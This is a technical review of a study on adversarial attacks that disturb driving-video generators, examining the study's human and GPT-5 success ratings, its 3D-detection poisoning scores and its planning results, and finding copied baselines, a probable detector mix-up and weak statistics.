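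People judged 41 per cent of the targeted attacks on DriveDreamer and 55 per cent of those on DriveDreamer-2 successful. GPT-5, applying the same criteria, judged 19 and 30 per cent successful. People judged 32 per cent of the untargeted attacks on DriveDreamer-2 successful. Guo and colleagues report that this rate is 28 per cent higher than the rate on DriveDreamer, which implies a rate of 25 per cent there.

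They suggest that better generators are easier to attack because such generators follow their conditions more closely and carry a small disturbance more reliably from frame to frame. This is plausible, but the evidence is a difference of 14 videos in 100 between two generators that differ in many other ways. With 100 videos, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points in either direction.

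Twenty adult volunteers with driving experience each rated 20 videos, and at least two people rated every video. These figures would be consistent if each volunteer rated 20 videos per setting, which would mean four ratings per video. If each volunteer rated only 20 videos in total, there would be 400 ratings, too few to cover the 400 videos in the four main settings twice, and the partial versions of the attack add another 800 videos.

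### What the score measures

The scoring rule doesn't separate a change in meaning from poor image quality. Three invented videos, scored strictly by the written criteria, show the problem:

| Invented video | Semantic | Logical | Decision | Final score | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred and jerky in all views, but with the right content | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 | yes |
| Sharp in all views, but a bus turns into a truck in each | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | no |
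| As bad as possible in one view, faultless in the other five | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.22 | no |

The second video is close to Guo and colleagues' example of a successful attack. Either their raters gave a bad semantic score to a vehicle that was recognisable but wrong, or the real video had other faults. Guo and colleagues also list a video with unclear road markings as a success, so poor image quality evidently counted in some cases.

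Guo and colleagues also report no success rate for unaltered video, so the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary generated videos that would also score above 0.5, is unknown. Ordinary generated driving video has many faults. When Liang and colleagues had ten annotators rate such videos from 1 to 10, the averages were mostly between 2 and 3, and the best system for physical plausibility scored 2.58. The two scales can't be converted, but it would be surprising if no unaltered video passed the threshold.

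The partial versions of the attack suggest, indirectly, that ordinary faults and blur explain only a small part of the 0.55. When the attack used only its first stage, people judged it successful in just three or four of every 100 videos, and unaltered DriveDreamer-2 videos should hardly look worse than those. The second stage alone visibly damaged the picture, but people judged it successful in only 11 of every 100. There is no such check for DriveDreamer, whose videos are much less realistic to begin with. The form also asked volunteers directly whether the attack had succeeded, which may have encouraged them to look for faults.

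### Why GPT-5 found fewer successes

Guo and colleagues think GPT-5 missed attacks that people noticed because it relies on how individual frames look and follows events only over short spans, so it overlooks a bus that gradually turns into a truck. They warn that developers who screen generated video with language models could let such attacks through.

Other studies also suggest that these models were poor at judging physical plausibility. *PhyDetEx* (2025) found that most video-understanding models tended to label generated clips as plausible by default. In *TRAVL* (2025), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 22 per cent on implausible videos and 21.3 per cent on matching plausible ones. The low scores on both kinds suggest that it was generally unreliable on this test, not just biased towards labelling videos as plausible.

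Newer models may do better. *Physis-Lang* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's ratings of physical realism agreed with human judgement in most cases. But those were general videos that nobody had tampered with, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would detect PhysCond-WMA.

Part of the gap may also exist because people were stricter about faults unrelated to the attack, but without ratings of unaltered video, nobody can tell how much this contributed. The overall rates also don't show which videos the raters disagreed on. People counted 55 successes in the 100 videos and GPT-5 counted 30, so they disagreed on at least 25 videos, and possibly many more.

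### Which changes make a label false

The success rate doesn't measure whether the picture still matches its boxes, which is what matters for training a detector. Guo and colleagues give reasons for ten of their successes. In three, the speed of movement was wrong while waiting at a red light. In three others, road markings or a crossing were missing or unclear, and in two the car drove unsafely. Only the remaining two involved a change of vehicle type, one from a bus to a truck and the other from a car to a truck.

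Those two changes, like a vehicle that vanishes, make a label false if the original box stays in the training set. Changing a green light to red or altering road markings doesn't, because neither traffic lights nor road markings are nuScenes detection classes. The share of videos with false labels could therefore be far lower than the 0.55 success rate, although some videos counted as failures may contain false labels too. Guo and colleagues found that a detector trained with altered video scored lower, but they don't report how many of its training labels were wrong.

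## February 2026: the effect of altered video on 3D detection

To find out what altered video does to a detector, Guo and colleagues added 800 frames from 100 altered videos to the nuScenes training set. They name FCOS3D, which works from single images, as the detector. They report these scores:

| Training data | DriveDreamer: mAP / NDS | DriveDreamer-2: mAP / NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 30.2 / 38.1 | no score |
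| Recordings and unaltered video | 30.9 / 38.3 | 31.7 / 43.5 |
| Recordings and altered video | 29.8 / 37.6 | 30.4 / 41.6 |

Scores were lower for altered video than for unaltered video with both generators. Guo and colleagues conclude that altered frames contaminate the training data and systematically harm detection, even though they look about as realistic as unaltered ones. That may be right, but only the bottom row appears to contain new measurements. The other scores match figures in the two generators' papers, where one pair has a different meaning.

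### How large the loss is

According to the abstract, detection performance fell by about 4 per cent, which is consistent with the fall in mAP. mAP fell by 1.1 points from 30.9 (3.6 per cent) with DriveDreamer and by 1.3 points from 31.7 (4.1 per cent) with DriveDreamer-2. NDS fell by 0.7 points (1.8 per cent) with DriveDreamer and by 1.9 points (4.4 per cent) with DriveDreamer-2.

A developer deciding whether to use generated video at all would compare the altered run with the real-only baseline. For DriveDreamer, the altered run scores 0.4 points lower in mAP and 0.5 points lower in NDS than that baseline, a relative drop of 1.3 per cent in each. The mAP loss is 1.1 points when measured against the run with unaltered video, which scored 0.7 points above the baseline.

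The NDS figures also give some indication of the kind of mistakes the detector made, because any change in mAP changes NDS by half as much. With DriveDreamer, the lower mAP explains 0.55 points of the 0.7-point drop in NDS. The other 0.15 points would come from errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attribute, but the true remainder could be zero because the scores have only one decimal place.

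With DriveDreamer-2, the lower mAP explains only 0.65 points of the 1.9-point drop in NDS. To account for the other 1.25 points, the five errors must have risen by 0.125 in total. Placing boxes an average of 12.5 centimetres further off would be enough to cause that rise, as would making headings about 7 degrees less accurate on average. Most of the NDS drop therefore came from the detector describing the objects it found less accurately.

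### How much altered video the detector saw

The amount of poisoned data depends on what Guo and colleagues mean by a frame. If a frame is a single camera image, 800 frames equal about 0.5 per cent of the 168,780 labelled training images. If it is one moment captured by all six cameras, they equal 2.8 per cent of the 28,130 training keyframes.

The larger figure is more likely. Each of the 100 videos supplied eight frames, and Zhao and colleagues trained DriveDreamer-2 on clips of eight moments, each shown from six cameras. If a frame were a single picture, the eight frames from each video could not be divided evenly among the six cameras.

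Frames from one clip show the same place moments apart, so the 800 frames would have given the detector only 100 short scenes, with less variety than 800 separate ones. At four frames per second, the rate at which Zhao and colleagues tested video quality, a clip lasts less than two seconds.

Some labels may also have been estimates. Annotators labelled only two frames per second of nuScenes video. Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both trained their generators at 12 frames per second, so they used computed boxes for the frames in between. If some of the 800 frames fall between the labelled keyframes, their boxes carry a small error unrelated to the attack.

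So few frames could plausibly change mAP by a point, since 420 Dream4Drive samples did so for Zeng and colleagues at normal training length. But most of that effect disappeared when they trained twice as long, and Guo and colleagues do not report their training length.

### Where the comparison scores come from

The four comparison scores for DriveDreamer are identical to the FCOS3D scores that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Training is partly random, so even a careful repeat would be unlikely to reproduce all four scores exactly. Guo and colleagues probably copied them, as they seem to have done with the realism scores for unaltered video.

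The DriveDreamer-2 column has a more serious problem. Guo and colleagues list 31.7 mAP and 43.5 NDS as the scores with unaltered generated video, but Zhao and colleagues report these as StreamPETR's scores with real training data alone. In their paper, adding unaltered generated video raised mAP by 0.9 to 1.2 points and NDS by 1.7 to 1.9.

Even without the original paper, the figures suggest a change of detector. The supposed DriveDreamer-2 baseline is 5.4 NDS points above FCOS3D's real-only score, but its mAP is only 1.5 points higher, which accounts for only 0.75 of those points. The rest must come from lower error on the detected objects.

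A published FCOS3D evaluation shows that the difference lies in velocity estimation. *Vision-Based 3D Detection*, a guide to the widely used MMDetection3D software library, reports an average velocity error of 1.33 metres per second for FCOS3D. NDS gives no credit for velocity once this error reaches 1, so FCOS3D gets none. StreamPETR uses earlier frames and had an error of only 0.33, which is worth 6.7 NDS points.

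Subtracting half the mAP from NDS leaves the points that a detector earned for accurate descriptions:

| Detector and training data | mAP / NDS | Points for accurate descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D, example in the software guide | 31.97 / 39.05 | 23.1 |
| FCOS3D, recordings only | 30.2 / 38.1 | 23.0 |
| FCOS3D, with altered DriveDreamer video | 29.8 / 37.6 | 22.7 |
| StreamPETR, recordings only | 31.7 / 43.5 | 27.7 |
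| Detector unclear, with altered DriveDreamer-2 video | 30.4 / 41.6 | 26.4 |

The results in the last row look much more like StreamPETR's than FCOS3D's. To score 26.4 points, FCOS3D, which estimates velocity from single images, would have to halve its velocity error or greatly reduce its other errors, and adding 800 altered frames would hardly do either. So the altered DriveDreamer-2 run probably used StreamPETR or a similar detector, although Guo and colleagues name only FCOS3D.

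If it was StreamPETR, the losses need different labels:

| Comparison | DriveDreamer, FCOS3D: mAP / NDS | DriveDreamer-2, probably StreamPETR: mAP / NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Altered video against recordings only | −0.4 / −0.5 | −1.3 / −1.9 |
| Altered against unaltered video | −1.1 / −0.7 | −2.2 to −2.5 / −3.6 to −3.8 |

The corrected DriveDreamer-2 losses are larger than the reported ones but no more reliable, because the baseline comes from another laboratory. Huang and colleagues' real-only StreamPETR baseline was 2.8 mAP points higher. The image size used for the 31.7 figure is also uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues give 448 by 256 pixels in their main text and 512 by 256 in their supplement. A different image size or training schedule alone could account for a 1.3-point loss.

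### Other differences between the two sets

A fair test would compare the altered frames with 800 unaltered frames made from the same maps and boxes at the same resolution. But if the DriveDreamer baseline was copied from Wang and colleagues, it used 4,000 samples, five times the number of altered frames.

If the benefit of unaltered images is proportional to their number, 800 of them would have raised mAP by only 0.14 points, to about 30.3. The altered run would then be about 0.5 points lower, instead of the reported 1.1. This assumption is only a rough guess, but it suggests that about half of the reported loss could come from comparing sets of different sizes.

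Resolution could also matter. Wang and colleagues enlarged images of 768 by 448 pixels to the size of the recordings, while Guo and colleagues report generating each camera view at 448 by 256, a third as many pixels. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall in a recording would be about 20 pixels tall in the 2023 images and 11 in the 2026 ones. Enlarging the images cannot restore the lost detail, so these frames would be worse for training a detector to find small and distant objects even if nobody had attacked the generator.

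Guo and colleagues also do not say which version of the attack produced the 800 frames. People judged 25 to 55 per cent of attacks successful, depending on the version and the generator. With eight frames per video, the set could therefore contain 200 to 440 frames from successful attacks, unless the team chose only successful videos. Researchers would need this number to study how harm grows with the amount of poisoned data.

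Guo and colleagues do not say where the maps and boxes for the 100 videos came from. The target images for the attack came from the nuScenes validation set, on which researchers usually test detectors. If the maps and boxes came from there too, the detector trained on the layouts of scenes on which it was later tested, which could raise its score and hide some of the harm. The earlier augmentation experiments with both generators took their maps and boxes from the training set.

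### How altered video could mislead a detector

The harm most likely comes from a mismatch between images and their labels. Guo and colleagues attribute the harm to semantic and physical inconsistencies in the video, but they did not trace these inconsistencies to particular training examples. The steps below are an inference from how the attack and the detector work.

The attack disturbs video generation but does not change the stored bounding boxes. Guo and colleagues do not describe how they labelled the altered frames, so we can only assume that they reused these boxes, as developers normally do.

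During training, FCOS3D projects the centre of each 3D box into the image. *FCOS3D*, the paper that introduced the detector, explains that this projected centre alone determines which points in the image are trained to predict the object. The procedure does not check whether the object is visible there.

Suppose the attack removes a van 20 metres ahead from the video, but its bounding box stays in the labels. Training then rewards the network for predicting a van, with a certain size and distance, where the image shows only empty road. A few such examples may have little effect, but enough of them will make the detector raise more false alarms, which lowers precision.

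Adding an object has the opposite effect. One target picture contained a new silver car in the nearest lane. If that car appears in the video without a box, training treats the points covering it as background. The network then learns to ignore something that looks like a car, which lowers recall. Adding the "SLOW DOWN" sign would not lower recall, because signs are not a nuScenes detection class.

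If a bus turns into a truck in the altered video, the old label still has the class and dimensions of a bus. FCOS3D estimates distance partly from how large a vehicle looks, so wrong dimensions could distort its depth estimates. These label errors might reduce AP for both classes and increase the size and position errors for the vehicles the model still detects.

A wrong speed can put a correctly drawn object in the wrong place. In a clip of eight frames at four frames per second, the last frame comes 1.75 seconds after the first, so a van moving 2 metres per second slower than its boxes would end up 3.5 metres behind them. This position error could reduce the NDS of FCOS3D, but the speed error itself could hardly do so, because FCOS3D already scores zero for velocity.

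An error in the recording car's own speed could affect many more labels. Guo and colleagues don't specify which vehicle moved wrongly in their red-light examples. If the recording car should be stationary but the video shows it rolling forward at 2 metres per second, after 1.75 seconds every parked car, cone and barrier ahead looks 3.5 metres closer than its box.

### How many labels would have to be wrong

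An error in the whole view could affect roughly 20 times as many boxes as an error in one object. The nuScenes validation scenes contain about 20 objects per keyframe, and at that density the training set would have about 570,000 boxes. One false box in each of the 800 frames would make up only 0.14 per cent of them. If the recording car's movement were wrong in all 800 frames, about 16,000 boxes, or 2.8 per cent, could be out of place.

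A false-label rate of 0.14 per cent, spread evenly over the classes, would be unlikely to reduce mAP by a full point. The effect could be larger if the errors fell mostly on rare classes. Since mAP averages ten classes, if only buses were affected, their AP would have to fall by 11 points to produce the reported 1.1-point loss. In MMDetection3D's published evaluation, buses have an AP of 29.4 and trucks 22.3, so losses of this size are possible but would be easy to see.

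Guo and colleagues publish only average scores, but scores for each class would help to test the explanation. If changed vehicles caused the harm, AP should fall for buses, trucks and cars but hardly at all for traffic cones and barriers. AP should fall for cones and barriers too if the cause was the recording car's movement or low resolution.

Experiments with Dream4Drive offer some indirect evidence on how wrong labels affect 3D detection. Zeng and colleagues found that inserting objects at close range, which may have left labels on hidden objects, helped less than inserting them farther away. With close insertions, mAP was still 3.6 points higher than with the same length of training on real data alone, so any such labels did not cancel the benefit of the added objects. Distant insertions may also have helped more because detectors often struggle with distant objects.

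The comparison of pasted and redrawn objects concerns much smaller mismatches. At double training length, the lower heading error with pasted objects contributed only 0.19 points to NDS, and position error was slightly larger, at 62.4 centimetres against 61.6 with redrawn objects. Exact alignment did not improve every measure, and because pasted objects also look less realistic, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of alignment.

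Two further runs could isolate the effect of false labels. The first would use the same altered frames after annotators had corrected their boxes. If false labels caused the damage, correcting them should remove most of it. The second would use unaltered frames with a similar number of boxes deliberately removed, moved or given the wrong class. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* notes that world models can invent objects and violate physical laws without any attack, so even unaltered frames may contain some false labels.

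### Whether the loss could be chance

Guo and colleagues give one score for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. Two training runs on identical data can produce different scores because the software starts from random values and shuffles the images. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how much FCOS3D's scores vary for this reason.

If mAP has a standard deviation of s across repeated runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 · s. Researchers often look for a difference at least twice that large. The 1.1-point loss in mAP would meet this threshold if s were below 0.39 points, but the 0.4-point loss compared with recordings alone would meet it only if s were below 0.14 points.

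In the Dream4Drive experiments, results from three random sets of scenes differed by at most 0.2 mAP points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.1. If FCOS3D's results varied as little, the 1.1-point loss would be far too large to attribute to chance, and the 0.4-point loss would probably be just large enough to rule chance out. However, the Dream4Drive runs used StreamPETR and came from one laboratory and one set-up.

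Differences between set-ups can be much larger. The FCOS3D example from MMDetection3D scores 31.97 mAP, 1.8 points above the real-only baseline in the 2026 table, and its NDS is about 1 point higher. Part of this gap may come from fine-tuning, because the guide offers a fine-tuned version that performs better and does not specify which version produced the example. According to the guide, users should also adjust the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, if they train on a different number of processors. A laboratory that forgot to do so could get a different score from the same data.

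*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2023) finds that training tricks can affect performance more than the designs researchers want to compare, and can even lead them to wrong conclusions. Guo's comparison is especially vulnerable to this problem if, as seems likely, its baselines came from other laboratories. Repeating the altered run would not help, because every repeat would have the same difference in set-up.

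A better experiment would train the same detector several times in each of three settings: on recordings alone, on recordings plus 800 unaltered frames, and on recordings plus 800 altered frames. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.3 points, five runs per setting would be just enough to detect a 0.4-point difference by the same rule.

### Unaltered video can cost as much

A loss of this size also occurred without an attack. In the equal-length comparison by Zeng and colleagues, Panacea's unaltered video lowered mAP by 1.3 points, the same loss that Guo and colleagues attribute to altered DriveDreamer-2 video. This is more than three times the 0.4-point difference between using altered DriveDreamer video and using recordings alone.

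The amounts of video were very different, however. Panacea's score matches the one that Huang and colleagues reported for 23,000 generated samples, nearly 29 times as many as the 800 altered frames. That many generated samples can take up a large part of the detector's training and leave less for recordings, but 800 frames can displace less than 3 per cent of the recorded examples. If the loss with altered video is real, bad frames are therefore a more likely cause than too few recordings.

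### Whether stronger generators are more vulnerable

Guo and colleagues take the larger losses with DriveDreamer-2, along with its higher attack success rates, as evidence that stronger generators are more vulnerable. The mAP losses offer little support for this. Scores are given to one decimal place, so losses of 1.1 and 1.3 points could both be 1.2 before rounding. The NDS losses of 0.7 and 1.9 differ more clearly, but the detector probably changed too, which could explain the difference. StreamPETR combines information from several frames, so objects that change or move wrongly over time could reduce its accuracy more than that of a detector that processes one image at a time. It also has several NDS points from velocity to lose, whereas FCOS3D has none.

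The generators also differ in ways other than quality. DriveDreamer keeps the parameters of an image generator fixed and adds new layers, while Zhao and colleagues built DriveDreamer-2 by retraining all the parameters of a video generator. DriveDreamer receives each box as a list of numbers, but DriveDreamer-2 receives it as a drawing projected onto the image, which could change how easily a disturbance to the box features spreads through the picture. Guo and colleagues also trained their own copy of DriveDreamer but downloaded DriveDreamer-2. With only two generators to compare, any of these differences could be responsible.

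Results from outside driving suggest that a model's structure can matter more than its general strength. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) tests four world models with attacks that distort either their representation of the current state or their prediction of how it will change. Attacks on the current state worked on all four models, but attacks on the prediction failed on one, r2Dreamer. The part of r2Dreamer that makes the prediction does not receive the observation directly, so the disturbance hardly reaches it.

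Two of the models were most vulnerable in the Wall task and less so in Push-T, where the attack also has to change the movement of a T-shaped block. Attacks on another model, Cosmos 3, easily made its predictions wrong, but steering them towards a chosen result was difficult. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, targeted attacks succeeded more often than untargeted ones. The models and attacks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results give no reason to expect vulnerability to simply rise with quality.

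DriveDreamer-2 would allow a more controlled test. Zhao and colleagues built one version that joins the six camera views into one wide picture and another that links them through separate layers. Both use the same underlying video generator, but the wide-picture version has an FVD score of 55.7 and the other 94.6 (lower is better), so the wide-picture version makes more realistic video. Researchers could attack both versions and train the same detector on equal numbers of frames from each. This would show whether the more realistic version does more damage, with far fewer other differences that could explain the result.

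## The planning result and how detection errors reach a planner

Guo and colleagues also report that their attack made path planning worse. The L2 error, the average distance between the planned and the recorded path, rose 13.8 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.33 metres. The collision rate rose from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent, a relative increase of 26.7 per cent. The abstract gives a loss of about 20 per cent, which matches the average of the two relative increases.

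The increases amount to 4 centimetres and two or three planned paths, although they look much worse than the 4 per cent loss in detection. It is also doubtful whether anyone trained a planner on altered video to obtain them.

### Where the planning scores come from

| Score | ST-P3 | VAD | DriveDreamer | DriveDreamer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 error (m) | 2.11 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
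| Collision rate (%) | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

ST-P3 and VAD are end-to-end planners. The first three systems have the same scores in the 2023 DriveDreamer paper, so only the scores under attack seem to be new measurements. The same seems to be true of the detection scores.

The DriveDreamer scores are for paths that the generator itself predicted. DriveDreamer averages features from inside its diffusion network over the image and joins them to an encoding of the car's past motion. A small network turns the result into a path. For the planning test, the motion input included the past path, velocity, acceleration and a command such as "turn left".

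Guo and colleagues do not report a planning score for their own copy of DriveDreamer without the attack, so some of the 4 centimetres may come from differences between the two copies.

### Attack on a planner, or poisoned training data?

The abstract describes a poisoning result, in which training on altered video made planning worse. If this description is accurate, the team retrained a planner on altered video and tested it on ordinary recordings, which would be direct evidence that altered video can harm planning through the training data.

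The rest of the paper doesn't describe such an experiment. Guo and colleagues added the 800 altered frames to the training set for 3D detection, and they mention no retrained planner, no amount of video for planning and no training length. They name ST-P3 and VAD as baselines, but the new scores don't fit either. If they had trained those planners on altered video, the L2 error would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.33 metres for VAD and from 2.11 to 0.33 metres for ST-P3. Only DriveDreamer's own path output makes sense as the baseline.

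The other reading is that Guo and colleagues disturbed the map and box features while DriveDreamer was running and recorded the path it then predicted. The disturbance could reach the path through the features that DriveDreamer takes from its diffusion network. This would be an evasion attack, which leaves training unchanged. It would matter for a car that plans with a world model while driving, if an attacker could interfere with the onboard software, but it would not be evidence about poisoned training data.

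This second reading fits the table and the description better. The planning figures therefore probably don't measure poisoning at all.

### Two or three more collisions

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) gives 6,019 samples for evaluating planners on nuScenes, and 0.04 per cent of that is 2.4 samples. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, count 4,819, and 0.04 per cent of that is 1.9 samples. The two counts differ by exactly eight keyframes for each of the 150 validation scenes, probably because evaluating a plan requires some recorded motion before it and three seconds of recorded motion after it.

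In 6,019 samples, the collision rates correspond to about nine colliding paths without the attack and eleven with it. If collisions were independent, a count of nine would typically vary by about three through chance alone. The variation is probably larger here, because neighbouring samples are half a second apart and one awkward moment can produce several collisions in a row.

Some of these collisions may not be real. The usual scoring method divides the ground into 0.5-metre squares and marks the ones that objects occupy. Zhai and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of human drivers' recorded paths overlapped an occupied square, although the cars had hit nothing. With 0.6-metre squares, the share rose to 3 per cent. A path that shifts by 4 centimetres can enter an occupied square and count as a collision without coming much closer to anything.

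Guo and colleagues calculate the L2 error with ST-P3's scoring method, which averages the gaps over the first second, the first two seconds and the first three seconds, and then averages those three results. The first second counts in all three and so has 61 per cent of the weight, while the last second has only 11 per cent. For the six gaps in the earlier example, which have a plain average of 0.3 metres, this method gives 0.19. The score is therefore a weak measure of whether a planner handles a hazard two or three seconds away.

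UniAD, another end-to-end planner, uses a different scoring method, so figures from different papers often can't be compared. The DriveDreamer paper lists UniAD's L2 error as 1.65 metres beside the other systems' averages, but Zhai and colleagues' table shows that 1.65 is UniAD's error at three seconds and its average is 1.03 metres.

### A planner without cameras

Zhai and colleagues built AD-MLP to test how well a planner could score without camera or lidar input. It receives 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four past frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A network with two hidden layers turns these into a path for the next three seconds. None of the inputs indicate whether a pedestrian is in the way.

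| Input to AD-MLP | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past path | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Past path and acceleration | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Past path, acceleration and velocity | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| All of these and the command | 0.29 | 0.19 |

With all its inputs, AD-MLP had a lower L2 error than VAD but a higher collision rate. In much of nuScenes, the car drives almost straight ahead, so continuing its past motion usually gives a path close to the human driver's. The command also contains information about the future path, because researchers derive it from whether the recorded car moves more than 2 metres to the side in the next three seconds. Adding the command reduced the L2 error by 6 centimetres, more than the attack on DriveDreamer supposedly added.

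DriveDreamer adds visual features to the kind of motion input that AD-MLP uses alone, and both planners have an L2 error of 0.29 metres. DriveDreamer does better only on collision rate, with 0.15 per cent against AD-MLP's 0.19, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the visual features make driving safer. Under attack, DriveDreamer's collision rate is also 0.19 per cent, so the attack may have made the visual features useless for avoiding collisions. But the benefit of vision and its loss each amount to a difference of only two or three paths, so neither is well established.

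*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) repeated the AD-MLP experiment without the car's past path, which might have leaked information about the correct answer. It still found that the car's own motion dominates open-loop scores on nuScenes. These scores are therefore a poor test of how poisoned video affects a planner. A planner could lose much of its ability to recognise other road users and still score well by continuing at the same speed.

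### Tests in which the plan moves the car

If a planner doesn't brake for a pedestrian, the car hits the pedestrian in a closed-loop test, but in an open-loop test the recorded car still brakes because the human driver saw the danger. Half a second later, the planner receives the slower speed as input and can score well by continuing to slow down.

Bench2Drive tests planners on 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. According to *ReAL-AD* (2025), which uses this benchmark, the routes belong to a collection with 44 kinds of scenario and 23 kinds of weather. Its success rate is the share of routes a planner completes without a violation. Its driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations.

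AD-MLP performs badly when it controls the vehicle. *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, reports that AD-MLP had a success rate of 1 per cent and a driving score of 29.0. TCP, a planner that uses camera input, had a success rate of 10 per cent and a driving score of 48.5. AD-MLP also had the highest L2 error in *DriveE2E*'s open-loop test, where traffic was more varied than in nuScenes. This suggests that open-loop scores can be informative when scenes are difficult enough that driving straight ahead often fails.

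Guo and colleagues did not run a closed-loop test, so even if they trained a planner on altered video, one could not tell from their scores whether it drove worse.

### From a missed box to a wrong path

In a modular system, separate programs run in sequence, and each passes explicit results to the next. The detector outputs boxes, and a tracker links boxes from successive frames into one track per object. A forecaster extends each track into the future, and the planner searches for a path that avoids the objects' forecast positions. Each program usually has only the previous program's output to work with, so an object that the detector misses may be missing from the planner's input.

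How long the detector misses an object can matter more than how often it misses objects overall. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 8.3 metres to stop. To keep the example simple, the detector runs twice a second and the car brakes as soon as it detects the pedestrian:

| Misses in a row | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
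|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | stops 11.7 m short |
| 1 | 15 m | stops 6.7 m short |
| 2 | 10 m | stops 1.7 m short |
| 3 | 5 m | hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h |

Three misses in a row on the same pedestrian cause a crash here, whereas three misses spread over three pedestrians would do no harm. Once a tracker has started a track, it can often bridge a short gap in detections by assuming the object is still there, but it can't help with a pedestrian the detector has never found.

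A misplaced box can cause less obvious harm. If the box of a parked car jumps half a metre towards the road between two frames half a second apart, the tracker may estimate that the car is moving at 1 metre per second. If the forecaster extends that motion for three seconds, the car's predicted position is 3 metres into the road, about the width of a lane. The planner may then brake unnecessarily or swerve into something else. Both boxes could still count as correct in mAP at the 1, 2 and 4 metre limits.

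False detections can reach the planner in the same way. A box for a van that isn't there may cause an emergency stop if it appears in the car's lane, but makes no difference if it appears in a car park behind the car.

### End-to-end planners pass on features

UniAD has modules for similar tasks, but they pass each other features, not only finished boxes. Its tracking and mapping modules feed two prediction modules, one for the motion of objects and one for the space they will occupy (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*). A planning module then produces the path. VAD has less clearly separated modules and represents objects and roads as sets of vectors.

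Features can carry more information than a box. If the detector assigns a pedestrian low confidence, the features may still contain enough evidence for the planner to slow down. But they can also pass on errors that don't appear in the boxes, so a good mAP doesn't guarantee a good plan. Training the modules together may help the planner compensate for common detection errors, but not necessarily new ones.

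Zhang and colleagues measured how trained UniAD and VAD models respond when an attacker alters their camera images. Because these attacks change the input rather than the training data, the results show how errors spread through a planner but not how much harm poisoned video would do. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed the alterations using a different model.

| Test | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
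| L2 error, undisturbed | 1.08 m | 0.73 m |
| L2 error, white-box attacks | 1.56 to 2.55 m | 0.93 to 1.35 m |
| L2 error, black-box attacks | 1.93 to 2.23 m | 0.76 to 1.21 m |
| Driving score in CARLA, before → after | 39.4 → 37.9 | 37.7 → 25.6 |
| Emergency-braking success in CARLA, before → after | 14.5% → 7.3% | 14.5% → 0% |

VAD's undisturbed error is about twice the 0.37 metres in Guo and colleagues' table, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues use UniAD's scoring method.

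In the open-loop tests, the attacks degraded UniAD more than VAD. In the simulator, VAD's driving score fell by 12 points and UniAD's by only 1.5. The simulator attack added a single disturbance pattern to every image, so the tests aren't identical, and both models drove poorly even without it. Still, the reversal suggests that a change in L2 error poorly predicts how much worse a car will drive.

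The team also trained UniAD to resist disturbances by adding noise to the images and to the links between modules, repeating each setting 20 times. Noise on the link from tracking to motion forecasting protected UniAD more than any other single kind, and leaving it out caused the largest planning errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this link is important and fragile, which fits the example of the parked car that seems to move.

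Their pictures show the same kind of failure. After an attack on the images, UniAD predicted that many parked vehicles would drive off. The path it planned around this imaginary traffic ran into a stationary vehicle on the left. The errors were far larger when the attacker could disturb every module and targeted the plan directly. The team's defence reduced UniAD's error in that test by 3.49 metres, or 58 per cent, which implies an error of about 6 metres without it.

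### How altered video could mislead a planner in training

An end-to-end planner learns largely by comparing its path with the human driver's. If a developer adds generated video, the natural planning label is the path from the original recording. Some changes to the video could then make that label wrong while leaving every detection label correct.

In the altered video where a green traffic light turns red, the boxes remain correct. But if the recorded driver continued through the junction, a planner trained on that video would learn to drive through a red light. Turning a bus into a truck makes the detection label false but hardly changes the right path. If a pedestrian vanishes and the recorded car still brakes, the detection label and the recorded path are both wrong, and the planner may learn to brake on an empty road. These effects follow from how planners learn, but nobody has measured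 them for PhysCond-WMA.

There is some evidence that planners make larger errors when generated video doesn't match its object boxes. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study supported by Waymo, used generated video to test a planner trained on real video. Over five seconds, the planner's average distance from the recorded path was 0.75 metres with real video and 0.86 metres with generated video. Without the object boxes as input, the generator put vehicles in different places, and the error rose to 1.12 metres. Removing the map had a smaller effect, with an error of 0.91 metres.

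The problem didn't show up in FVD, the usual measure of video realism, which was 39.9 with the boxes and 39.0 without them. By that measure, the videos with misplaced vehicles were slightly more realistic. A developer could therefore use a planner's output to check generated video, as long as the planner was trained on clean data.

The same study trained a planner on untampered generated video. Fine-tuning on a million generated videos and then on real ones gave an error of 0.733 metres, only 1.8 per cent lower than the 0.747 metres from the same number of steps on real video alone. If Guo and colleagues' 13.8 per cent loss did come from training, it would be surprisingly large by comparison, unless altered video harms a planner much more than ordinary generated video helps it.

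### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

mAP gives the same weight to a missed pedestrian in front of the car as to one far behind it. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score that depends on what the error does to the plan. They call it PKL, for planning KL-divergence.

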